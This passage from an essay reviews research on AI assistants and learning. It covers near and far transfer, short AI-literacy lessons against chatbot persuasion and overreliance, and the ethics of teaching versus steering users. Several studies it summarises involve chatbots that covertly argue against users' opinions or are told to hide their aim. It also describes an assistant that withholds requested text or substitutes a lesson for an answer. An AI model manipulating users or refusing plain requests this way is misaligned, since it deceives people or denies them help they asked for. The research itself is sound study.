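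People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages even did better alone than the group who never had the assistant, by 1.8 discs. But this compares the most engaged users with a whole group of ordinary players. The researchers found that neither people's first move before help was available, their confidence in it, nor their rating of their own skill explained the pattern. Yet these measures barely predicted how well people played even in the group without AI, so better players may simply have talked more about their reasoning.

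The researchers also tested whether the wording of a message changes the help people get. They rewrote real messages while keeping the game and the rest of the conversation the same. The assistant gave more direct answers when the new message asked for the next move, and more often described the state of the board when it asked about the previous move. Users can therefore get more explanation by asking differently, but the test involved no further play, so it doesn't show that they would learn more.

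Requiring people to state a thought might not be enough, either. Many of the messages that counted as thinking aloud proposed a move and asked if it was any good. These messages were much more likely to get a direct answer than other kinds of thinking aloud. A user who had to type some reasoning before every reply could easily learn to guess a move and wait for the correction.

### Near and far transfer

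The second brief and the later puzzles tested near transfer. The topic changed, but people still had to write a workplace brief for a client or a city. The Othello positions were also new, but the same traps around the corners decided them. Far transfer would mean that planning briefs with an assistant also made someone better at planning a meeting without one, or that practicing Othello helped them think ahead in a negotiation.

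In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed judging how far a skill has to carry by the situation as well as the subject, including how much time has passed, where the person is and what they are trying to achieve. By this standard, a doctor who draws a frequency tree for a new disease in the classroom where they learned the method has barely transferred the skill. Drawing one six months later in a busy clinic is harder, even for a disease covered in the lesson.

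Far transfer is difficult partly because people have to recognize for themselves when a skill applies. Every problem in the tutorial calls for a tree, but a newspaper reader has to notice a missing base rate unprompted. People can fail to notice it even when they know how to draw the tree, so a test that tells them which method to use would overestimate how much they will use it in everyday life.

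There is little sign that lessons that were compared with nudges or taught by assistants carry over to very different tasks. Asher and colleagues' tutored group did no better than the others on types of problem they had not practised. In the Swedish dormitories, tips about electricity did not measurably reduce warm water use. Small effects are possible in both trials, but the untrained tasks were not even very different from the trained ones.

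The evidence on whether skills last is nearly as limited for assistants. The cover-letter experiment had a follow-up after one day, and Kewenig and colleagues followed up after three, asking only about the topics. A few learning experiments had a test after a week. School trials of AI tutors lasted months, but they mostly tested students at the end of the programme, when the tutor was still part of their lessons or had only just been removed. Steckelberg and colleagues' tutorial would have looked successful in most of these designs, because its students did not forget the calculation until the fourth week.

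### A trial that would settle more of this

A better trial would randomly assign people to work for two months with one of three assistants: one that answers directly, one that asks for their own answer first, or one that teaches and gradually withdraws its help. A fourth group would do the same work without AI. All four groups would spend about the same time on the work, so that the effect of extra practice could not be mistaken for the effect of better teaching. The work should involve a skill with clear right answers, such as interpreting statistics in reports.

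Everyone would take a test without AI before the trial began. Afterwards, researchers would measure three things:

- Near transfer: how well people solve new problems of the practised kind without an assistant.
- Far transfer: whether they use the skill without AI in a task that doesn't mention it, such as deciding whether to believe a news story.
- Judgment of advice: overreliance and underreliance on an assistant that makes some deliberate mistakes.

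Researchers should test people at the end of the two months, then one month and six months after that. Taking the first two tests is also practice and may raise scores on the third, so some people in each group should take only the last one. Researchers would also need to record how much people used AI between tests, since those who went back to asking it for answers would have had less practice than the rest. Half of the taught group could get a short booster session every month, to see whether this makes their skills last longer.

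The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly this many people:

people per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, close to what Kewenig and colleagues found on the second brief, would take 16/0.04 = 400 people per group. If half of them dropped out before the last test, as happened in that experiment, the researchers would have to recruit 800 per group, or 3,200 in total. Paying people well to return would be cheaper than recruiting twice as many, and would reduce the risk that only the most motivated came back.

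By the same formula, groups of about 150, like those of Kewenig and colleagues, are large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.33. A smaller true effect would usually reach significance only when chance inflated the estimate. Their estimate of 0.21 may therefore be too high, and a new trial should probably be larger than the formula gives for 0.21.

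## Can short lessons about AI protect users from following it wrongly?

Nobody can learn every subject they might ask an assistant about, so lessons in AI literacy teach people how assistants go wrong on any subject. Some take only a minute or two. In several experiments, these lessons changed how people responded to AI, but it is less clear that they made people better at judging what it told them.

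### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read the lesson and others did not. Everyone then discussed a political topic with a chatbot that tried to change their opinion, usually by arguing against it.

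In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. People's trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

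Warnings look less protective when their effect is measured in points rather than percentages. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points, or a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate than 48%, but the difference makes "roughly half" less certain.

The warning could count as either a boost or a nudge. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, and people saw this one just before they needed it. But it also contained a general fact about language models that people could remember and apply to any chatbot. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side their chatbot would take, and this did not protect them noticeably better than the general warning alone. People may have been able to apply the general fact themselves, though this was easy to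 do when they read about persuasion immediately before a conversation about politics.

Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only straight after the conversation. If people were still harder to persuade a month later, with no warning on the screen, we could reasonably say they had gained a competence. Until someone tests this, the warning is best described as an educative nudge.

A warning also has to contain something people don't already know. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to inform users when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions,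 including one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

At least 98% of people in every group had realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more. But this protection depends on the company that runs the chatbot being honest about its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning, by contrast, doesn't need the company's cooperation.

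Warnings don't prevent some kinds of influence. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contentious issues, and biased autocomplete suggestions shifted their opinions towards the bias. Warning people beforehand made no difference, according to The Transmitter, and most people described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. People can probably resist an argument more easily than a suggested phrase because they recognise an argument as an attempt to change their mind.

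A warning about persuasion also helps less in daily life if assistants rarely try to persuade anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for several weeks. For some of them, the chatbot then spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. If that is typical, ordinary mistakes are a bigger danger to most users than hidden motives, and knowing about motives doesn't help users find mistakes.

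### Playing the part of a model

A longer lesson can explain why models make mistakes in the first place. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player is a language model in training. It has three stages:

1. The player predicts the next word of a text from a list of options with probabilities.
2. The player answers questions by imitating example answers.
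3. The player chooses between two acceptable answers and earns a reward for picking the one that people would prefer.

After each choice, players see a score and a short explanation, such as why models invent facts. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and learn how a model can persuade people with emotional appeals and personal details.

In an experiment with 274 Americans, 141 people played the game and the others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. The players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated purpose, as a scammer might, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as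 "featured".

Players had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot than the video group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 50% of the video group had complied, about 37% of the players would have. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. The experiment also involved no real money.

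It is unclear what protected the players. People who rated their AI literacy higher were no less likely to comply, so the literacy scores don't explain the effect. The questionnaire may have measured how confident people felt about AI, or the players may have benefited mainly from the material on persuasion.

Players also complied less with all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made people resist persuasion in general, but they see some signs of better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more on average than the video group did ($72 versus $63) and gave the scammer less ($43 versus $61). These averages exclude everyone who refused, and the groups were small.

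Another of the signs could even be bad. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did, which Fan and colleagues find encouraging because they classed its recommendations as ethical. But when they analysed its messages, they found that its most common tactics were biased information and appeals to scarcity, so players who had just learned how models manipulate users should perhaps have trusted it less.

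### Judging better or trusting less

The aim of AI literacy is discernment, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. General suspicion, by contrast, leads people to reject more of both. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure what people do with right advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user who has had no lesson treats the answers like this:

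| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong advice | 16 | 4 |

Before any lesson, a user might accept 90% of an AI's right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. After one lesson, those rates might fall to 70% and 60%. Overreliance has fallen, but only because the user accepts less of everything. After a better lesson, the user might still accept 90% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice.

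Psychologists often summarise such a table with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who treats right and wrong advice alike has a d′ of 0. In the example, the user's d′ starts at 0.44, drops to 0.27 after the first lesson and would reach 1.53 after the second.

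The warning experiments can't fill in the top row of such a table because every chatbot Orchinik and Rand used was trying to persuade. Nobody knows whether the warned participants would also have discounted a balanced account of the same issue. Their trust in AI stayed steady, which is a good sign, but a general rating of AI may not predict how someone treats a particular answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether such lessons make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

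### A lesson that made people reject good advice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent an average of four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a short general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was right on four and wrong on four.

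Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of the advice and, if anything, worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their d′, calculated from these averages, was about 0.37, half the control group's 0.73.

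Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion is the explanation, because it should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall a little. With 36 students and four wrong answers each, the experiment could easily have missed a larger drop. The sample is also too small to show that such lessons usually do harm. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

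The students may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Those who read the full text felt better informed about how it works and how to use it, but not clearly better informed about its limitations. They also took no longer to decide whether to use its advice. Across both groups, students who took longer accepted less of both the wrong and the right advice, so extra time alone might not have helped them tell the two apart.

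Telling people to be sceptical may not help either. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), Peters and Scharlau asked 131 German speakers to sort images, such as photographs and AI-generated pictures, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except in one stretch where its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. Everyone knew that the AI was good but made some errors. Half were also told to stay cautious and that human intuition is a useful guide to when an AI is wrong.

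The cautious group benefited slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed them almost as much as it harmed the others. People accepted far more right advice than wrong advice with or without the instruction. Many chatbots display a similar general reminder that they can make mistakes, and Peters and Scharlau's results give little reason to expect it to help much. Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify helped on only one of their two tasks.

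### A workshop with practice

French students seem to have learned more from a two-hour workshop. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 students aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make errors. In small groups, the students also predicted whether a given prompt would get a useful answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

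Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that students could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the students.

Students who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the vague prompts, while the control group used 66.7%. After using a vague prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgments of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

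The workshop can be compared with the other two lessons by treating a suggested prompt as a piece of advice, good if it was complete and bad if it was vague:

| Lesson | Good advice accepted, no lesson | Good advice accepted, lesson | Bad advice accepted, no lesson | Bad advice accepted, lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Instruction to stay cautious (Peters and Scharlau) | 85.9% | 85.1% | 46.0% | 44.2% |
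| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 79.2% | 74.4% | 66.7% | 51.5% |

The gap between how often people accepted good advice and how often they accepted bad advice shrank from 25 to about 14 points after the text, barely changed with the instruction, and grew from about 12 to 23 points after the workshop. Only the workshop showed any sign of helping people tell good advice from bad. Average d′, which measures that ability, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

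Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped students act on their doubts more than it helped them notice problems. Both matter because appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and then acting on the difference. A student who suspects that a prompt is too vague, for example, still has to know what to add. Students in the control group tended to get worse results when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept one, but students in the workshop group did not.

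The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not measure how good the students were at science. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less interested, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The students also had the chatbot throughout, and the test came only two days later. Clerc and colleagues say they do not claim that the learning lasts.

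### From general knowledge to a particular answer

People taught that language models make mistakes learn roughly how often to expect them, but not which answers are wrong. The sepsis doctor may know that an assistant is wrong one time in ten and still not know whether "47%" is one of the errors. In the experiments in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answers were correct and worse when the answers were wrong, so lowering trust alone would replace one kind of mistake with another.

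Feedback seems to help people learn how much to trust a particular assistant. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people saw the correct answer after each question, and within a few rounds they relied less on a model that kept getting answers wrong. But they didn't seem to respond to any subtle signs of error in the advice itself. People probably rarely get such feedback outside experiments.

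AI literacy might still help by prompting people to check AI answers more. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy reported checking more and were less inclined to suspend their own judgment. Once the researchers accounted for these habits, literacy had no clear separate link with harmful overreliance. The data are correlational, so careful people may instead be more likely to learn about AI.

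Research on misinformation gives some reason for optimism. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything, although such protection can fade. They also cite five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got better at telling true claims from false ones only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. A lesson about AI may similarly need a reminder at the moment of decision, which would combine a boost with a nudge.

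Puppart and Aru recommend teaching students both what language models do well and what they do badly, so that students know which tasks they can safely delegate. Such specific advice is more useful than a general caution, but it goes out of date faster. Someone who learned from the model in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments never to trust an assistant about films would now reject much correct advice from newer assistants.

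## Does teaching respect users' autonomy more than steering does?

Advocates of boosting defend it on moral as well as practical grounds. They argue that teaching respects people's autonomy (their ability to run their lives by their own judgment) more than steering does. If so, an assistant should perhaps teach users even when a nudge would work better. But philosophers have challenged this argument, and it is hardest to defend when the user only wanted an answer.

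### Why boosts seem more respectful

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's moral case for boosts is that they require people's cooperation. Unlike a default, a lesson can't change what people do while they are thinking about something else. People have to know what a boost is for before they can take part, so those who dislike its purpose can decline. Those who learn the skill can still decide not to use it.

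*It's time we put agency into Behavioural Public Policy* (Banerjee, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2024) explains why cooperation matters. It adopts a philosophical account in which people exercise agency when they act for reasons that they accept as their own. Someone who switches on a light to see what made a noise acts for a reason, while someone who brushes against the switch by accident does not, even though the light comes on in both cases. An employee who stays in a pension plan by default is closer to the accident, because she is unlikely to give the pre-filled form as her reason for saving. A boost, by contrast, works only if people accept the training, acquire the skill and use it when a problem comes up. Banerjee and colleagues treat each of these steps as a choice that people make for reasons.

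On this account, agency comes in degrees, so designers can improve a nudge without replacing it. If the assistant that ticks the order for sepsis tests also shows the symptoms behind its suggestion, the doctor can order the tests because of those symptoms.

Herzog and Hertwig borrow a stricter standard from the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that autonomous people must be able to subject their choices of actions, goals and values to "reasoned scrutiny". Herzog and Hertwig argue that boosts encourage such scrutiny and that nudges generally don't.

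To justify a nudge, its designer has to show that people are making a mistake and that the nudge would improve their lives. Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, argues that the designer of a boost doesn't have to show either, because a boost needs people to understand it, approve of it and actively take part.

This goes too far, because somebody still decides what to teach. For example, Franklin and colleagues taught people a rule for choosing between gambles that was bad advice for anyone who couldn't afford to lose. People could reject the rule, but only if they noticed that it ignored their circumstances. A lesson can contain its designer's view of a good choice just as a default can, and a learner who trusts the teacher may not examine it.

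### Does the label make a moral difference?

In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) argue that one cannot judge whether an intervention is permissible by classifying it as a nudge or a boost. They consider drawing the distinction by typical examples and by causal mechanisms, and conclude that neither approach gives the labels that moral significance without circular reasoning.

Resemblance to clear examples is a poor way to sort interventions into nudges and boosts, because the examples differ in several ways at once. Automatic enrolment is clearly a nudge and the frequency tree is clearly a boost. But the tree has several features that could matter. It takes effort, its purpose is visible, it teaches something true, and its teacher has nothing to sell. A casino's free course on betting systems would resemble the tree in being open, voluntary and educational, but not in being honest.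 To decide which resemblance matters, we have to know already what makes an intervention acceptable, and then calling it a nudge or a boost adds nothing.

It seems more promising to distinguish the two by mechanism, defining nudges as interventions that exploit biases and boosts as those that work through competence. But many interventions do some of each. Frequencies help partly because people find whole numbers easier to handle than percentages, which reflects automatic thinking as much as skill. A calorie label, which many people call a nudge, can work by giving someone a reason. An advocate of boosts could answer that anything bypassing a person's reasons isn't a true boost. Boosts would then respect agency by definition, and we would have to establish that an intervention respects agency before calling it a boost.

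This argument is compatible with a weaker claim, that boosts tend to be more respectful because they usually need cooperation. But in that case cooperation is what makes an intervention more respectful, and some nudges involve it while some boosts don't.

### When better understanding costs lives

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, raises a different problem: people who understand a risk better may make choices that leave more of them dead. His example is a graphic by Mike Pearson on breast cancer screening. It uses simple frequencies, as advocates of boosting recommend, to show what happens to 200 women with and without screening:

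| Outcome | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 4 | 3 |
| Go through treatment and survive | 8 | 12 |
| Have a harmless cancer that nobody finds | 3 | 0 |

Each column shows the same 15 women. Screening saves one of them, but three others are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Of the 12 women who survive after screening and treatment, 11 would have survived without screening, eight with treatment and three without ever knowing that they had cancer. A survivor who believes that screening saved her life is therefore probably wrong.

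Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic, but its leaflet gives the main trade-off in words. For every 200 women screened, one life is saved and three women are treated needlessly. That is about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 needless treatments a year. Bovens wonders whether the NHS feared that the picture would put women off, though he cites no evidence that it would. If 5% of the women who now attend screening stayed away, and their risk was average, about 65 more women would die each year and about 200 fewer would be treated needlessly. Bovens suggests that a health service might then choose to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

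Bovens was criticising the case for boosting made by Hertwig and his co-authors, who replied that the graphic omits false alarms, where a scan looks suspicious but the woman has no cancer, and the distress and medical harm that follow. They also argued that nobody should settle such a trade-off on women's behalf, least of all a medical industry with its own interests or officials who overlook how much people's preferences differ.

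The point about false alarms doesn't help them, because adding another harm to the picture would give women another reason to skip screening and worsen the conflict between understanding and saving lives. Their point about who should decide is much better. Whether one life is worth three needless treatments depends on how a woman weighs a small chance of early death against a larger chance of unnecessary surgery. A health service that hid the clearer picture to keep attendance up would be imposing its own answer.

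But Bovens can accept this. His example shows only that more people may die if we respect autonomy, not that nudges respect it as much as boosts do. Advocates of boosting can reasonably say that respecting autonomy is worth this risk, as long as they acknowledge it.

### Giving others permission to steer

Bovens also argues that people can be steered and remain autonomous. Advocates of boosting already accept this when people steer themselves. He reasons that if hiding the chocolate gives someone more control over their diet, so can asking a spouse to hide it or choosing an employer whose canteen encourages healthy eating. He extends the argument to governments. Citizens who elect a government can authorise it to nudge them, and keeping the nudges transparent and easy to resist would protect the minority who object.

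The argument is weaker for governments than for spouses. Someone who asks a spouse to hide the chocolate knows exactly what will happen and can call it off the same evening, but a voter chooses between whole programmes and may have voted for the losing side. Still, the personal version is convincing, and the reply to Bovens barely addresses it. Hertwig and his co-authors answer that they have nothing against seat belt laws or tobacco taxes and that boosting is one tool among many. That clarification is fair, but it doesn't explain why steering people who have knowingly asked for it would respect their autonomy less than teaching them does.

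For assistants, the relevant consent is the individual user's. A user who picks a study mode because it withholds answers has asked for the extra effort, but one who signed up for a general assistant hasn't, even if the terms of service allow it. Users also don't elect the company, although they can leave it.

Permission to steer someone also depends on the steering party's aims staying close to that person's own. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a policymaker and a person whose aims match on some issues but not others. The policymaker can keep nudging the person, or can teach them to overcome the bias that makes the nudge work, permanently and at no cost. In the model, the policymaker may refuse to teach even when teaching would currently be best for both, because a person who still has the bias can be nudged later when their aims conflict.

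The same logic could apply to a company and its users. Take some invented values. When their aims agree, a taught user is worth $1 a day more to the company than a nudged one. When their aims conflict, a taught user is worth $3 a day less, because they are harder to steer. If their aims agree today but will conflict on half of all later days, teaching earns the company $1 now and then loses it this much a day on average:

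0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1

The company would therefore prefer not to teach anyone it expected to keep for more than one more day. If conflicts arose on fewer than a quarter of days, the company would do better to teach. Hertwig and Ryall's result likewise depends on how often aims conflict and how patient the policymaker is. Real lessons also cost money, which makes teaching even less attractive.

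This supports boosts regardless of the labels. A skill still protects the person who learned it if the teacher's aims later change, whereas a nudge's value depends on the aims of whoever controls it at the time.

Bovens concludes that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" offer little help in judging whether a policy is acceptable, and that one has to look at the details. Hertwig and his co-authors reply that labels indicate the assumptions behind a policy and help policymakers find options. They add that treating the public as deficient, as they believe nudging did during the COVID-19 pandemic, damages trust. These are good reasons to keep the labels and use them carefully, but they don't show that a policy is better because it is called a boost. The original argument still supports a presumption in favour of boosts, as long as people know the purpose, can refuse and have some say.

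### Asking for an answer and getting a lesson

That presumption fails when the lesson is compulsory. Suppose a nurse at the end of a shift asks an assistant to translate a sentence for a patient's family, and it starts a grammar exercise instead. The assistant's designer has overridden her reasonable choice about how to spend her time, which is paternalism even if the aim is to make her more capable. She can ignore the grammar afterwards, but that doesn't give her back the time. The exercise also fails Banerjee and colleagues' condition that the person accept the training.

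The features that matter morally can be checked directly, without deciding what to call each design:

| Design | User knows its purpose | User can easily refuse | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid product recommendation with no label | No | No, because the user is unaware of it | Company |
| Sepsis tests ticked by default, with the reason shown | Yes | Yes, with one click | Hospital |
| An optional lesson below the answer | Yes | Yes, by ignoring it | User |
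| A lesson in place of the answer | Usually | No, except by leaving | Company |
| A request for the user's estimate, which the user switched on | Yes | Yes, by switching it off | User |

The compulsory lesson respects users' autonomy less than the ticked box does, although the lesson would normally count as a boost and the box as a nudge. Su and colleagues built a writing assistant that would not generate text until the draft contained an argument, and it has the same problem outside an experiment.

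The reasons that make compulsion easier to defend in other settings don't apply to an adult writing their own email. Students who enrol in a course have agreed to be taught, and a tutor that gave them every answer would defeat the purpose. Children can't yet judge which skills they will need. A hospital that makes its doctors practise reading scans without AI is mainly protecting patients, so it isn't being paternalistic.

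If lessons are on by default, with an opt-out, many users will keep them through inertia, so the developer is using a nudge to deliver a boost. If they are off by default, few users may find them. A developer could avoid both problems by asking new users which they prefer, but the answer will depend on the task. Someone may want an assistant to teach them Spanish but not tax law, so agreeing to lessons in general is weak consent to any particular lesson.

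J-PAL describes emails suggesting that Chilean students ask their assistant to act as a tutor. This approach comes closer to proper consent because the students could follow the suggestion for one question and ask for a plain answer to the next.

### Choosing one's own friction

Self-nudging seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, because the person who sets up the nudge is also its target. *Self-nudging toward physical activity* describes it as a mixture of slow and fast thinking. Someone has to think deliberately to put dumbbells in the office, but the dumbbells then prompt exercise without further thought. In Banerjee and colleagues' account of agency, automatic behaviour can still be a person's own if they set it in motion through a conscious plan.

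The best-studied example is one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open apps they want to use less. The reported 57% fall in openings after six weeks combines two changes. When one sec interrupted them, people gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time, and by the end they were also trying to open it 37% less often than in the first week. The fall is measured against the same people's earlier behaviour, and they had all decided to cut down, so some of them might have done so without one sec.

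It is less clear that one sec makes people reflect. In an online experiment with 500 people, researchers tested its features separately. Giving people an option to back out had the strongest effect, and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging them to deliberate did not. The app seems to work mostly by giving people an easy way out at the right moment. That is a good service to someone who asked for it, but the reasoned scrutiny Sen had in mind happened earlier, when the person chose which apps to restrict.

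A trial of a similar app, Wellspent, also casts doubt on whether self-nudging builds competence. Its users set time limits for social media apps and see a full-screen prompt when they reach them. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, the app reduced the time people spent on their most problematic apps but did not significantly improve their belief that they could control their use (self-efficacy). On this evidence, self-nudging's moral advantage comes more from users' consent than from any gain in skill.

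Some users continue to exercise that control over longer periods. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* that users of one sec occasionally took breaks from it, and that their overuse quickly subsided when they came back. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on one sec, describes a field study that followed 1,039 users for an average of 13 weeks. Some of them switched the interruptions off and on again on particular days of the week.

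These breaks need not be failures of willpower, since people who relax a rule at weekends and restore it on Monday are managing it. An assistant's user might likewise want to try a question before seeing the answer while studying, but get answers immediately while cooking. If the user couldn't suspend the setting, their earlier choice would override what they want an hour later, when they may know more about what they need.

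People may also be more willing to keep to a limit they chose themselves. ScienceAlert describes a 2026 study in which people who set their own screen-time limits were more likely to stick to them, and cut their smartphone use more on average, than people who did not choose their own.

But a setting helps only people who find and understand it. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends that people change the default settings of the services they use, but acknowledges that learning what the settings do may take time, effort and even guidance.

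It also matters whose behaviour the setting controls. Herzog and Hertwig count longer family meals as a boost, because parents can learn to arrange mealtimes so that their children eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens objects that the children learn nothing. The parents have gained a skill, which they use to nudge the children. Likewise, a manager who learns to configure an assistant so that employees must justify each request gains autonomy, but the employees, who are adults, do not.

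### When deferring is reasonable

Respecting autonomy also means respecting a decision to rely on someone else. Nobody can check everything they depend on, and people who trust a pharmacist with their prescriptions have more time for decisions they care about. Deference can also meet Banerjee and colleagues' standard for agency. Someone who accepts an answer because the adviser is usually right about similar questions has a good reason for accepting it, while someone who accepts it only because it was on the screen lacks agency.

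That reason is getting stronger as AI improves. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 80% of fairly typical emergency cases, and the physicians on 47%. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the figures were 83% and 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials.

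To see what this means for a physician who disagrees with such a system, suppose that the mistakes on the emergency cases were unrelated:

- The system alone is right in 0.80 × 0.53 = 42% of cases.
- The physician alone is right in 0.20 × 0.47 = 9% of cases.

When only one of the two is right, it is the system about 82% of the time and the physician the rest. If teaching raised the physician's accuracy to 60%, the system's share would still be about 73%. A case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other too, which would change these numbers. But however much their errors overlap, the cases where only the system is right will outnumber those where only the physician is. A physician with no special information about a patient should therefore usually defer to the system, and a design that encouraged her to trust her own judgment would harm her patients.

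The doctor may have information the system lacks, such as a symptom the patient mentioned but nobody typed in. And to defer for a good reason, she has to know how reliable the system is on this kind of case. She can learn this from independent tests and a published track record without becoming a better diagnostician. But a track record is an average, so someone still has to notice when a case differs from those in the tests, which takes some knowledge of both medicine and the system. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the people who took a chatbot's word for details in obscure films had a fair idea of how good chatbots were in general, but not of how bad they were at such details.

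Deference that is sensible for each person can also be bad for a group. Suppose three doctors judge the same case independently, each is right 75% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

If all three doctors follow the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, each becomes more accurate. But their decisions are now identical, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. The group's accuracy falls by four percentage points because the doctors no longer catch one another's mistakes. Institutions that rely on second opinions therefore have a reason to keep some judgments independent, even if no individual benefits. For example, doctors could record their own opinions before consulting the assistant, then count its answer as one more opinion.

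Other questions depend partly on the user's values, so an adviser can't look up the answer. An assistant may know the breast-screening figures better than any patient, but advising a woman to go also assumes that saving one life outweighs three needless treatments. She loses nothing by deferring on the figures, but if she defers on the recommendation, she adopts somebody else's priorities, perhaps without noticing that the advice depended on them. It would help if the assistant asked what she cares about before recommending anything. But people often discover what they care about by working through a choice, and under Sen's standard they must be able to examine their values as well as their actions.

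Many ordinary requests involve both calculation and personal judgment. An assistant can calculate the monthly cost of a mortgage far more reliably than a buyer can, but it can't determine how much risk the buyer's family should take on. To respect the buyer's autonomy, the assistant must make clear which part of its answer is calculation and which is recommendation, but the buyer doesn't need to learn the formula.

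### Who pays for teaching

Boosts take time and motivation, which some people have less of than others. A worker with two jobs gives up more for a ten-minute lesson than someone with a free evening. In the virtual-flat experiment, people from lower-income households did better with a default than with a decision tree. Even self-nudging may help some people more than others. In a field study of 1,809 users from the dissertation on one sec, traits such as self-awareness and cognitive reflection predicted how much people changed and whether they kept using the app.

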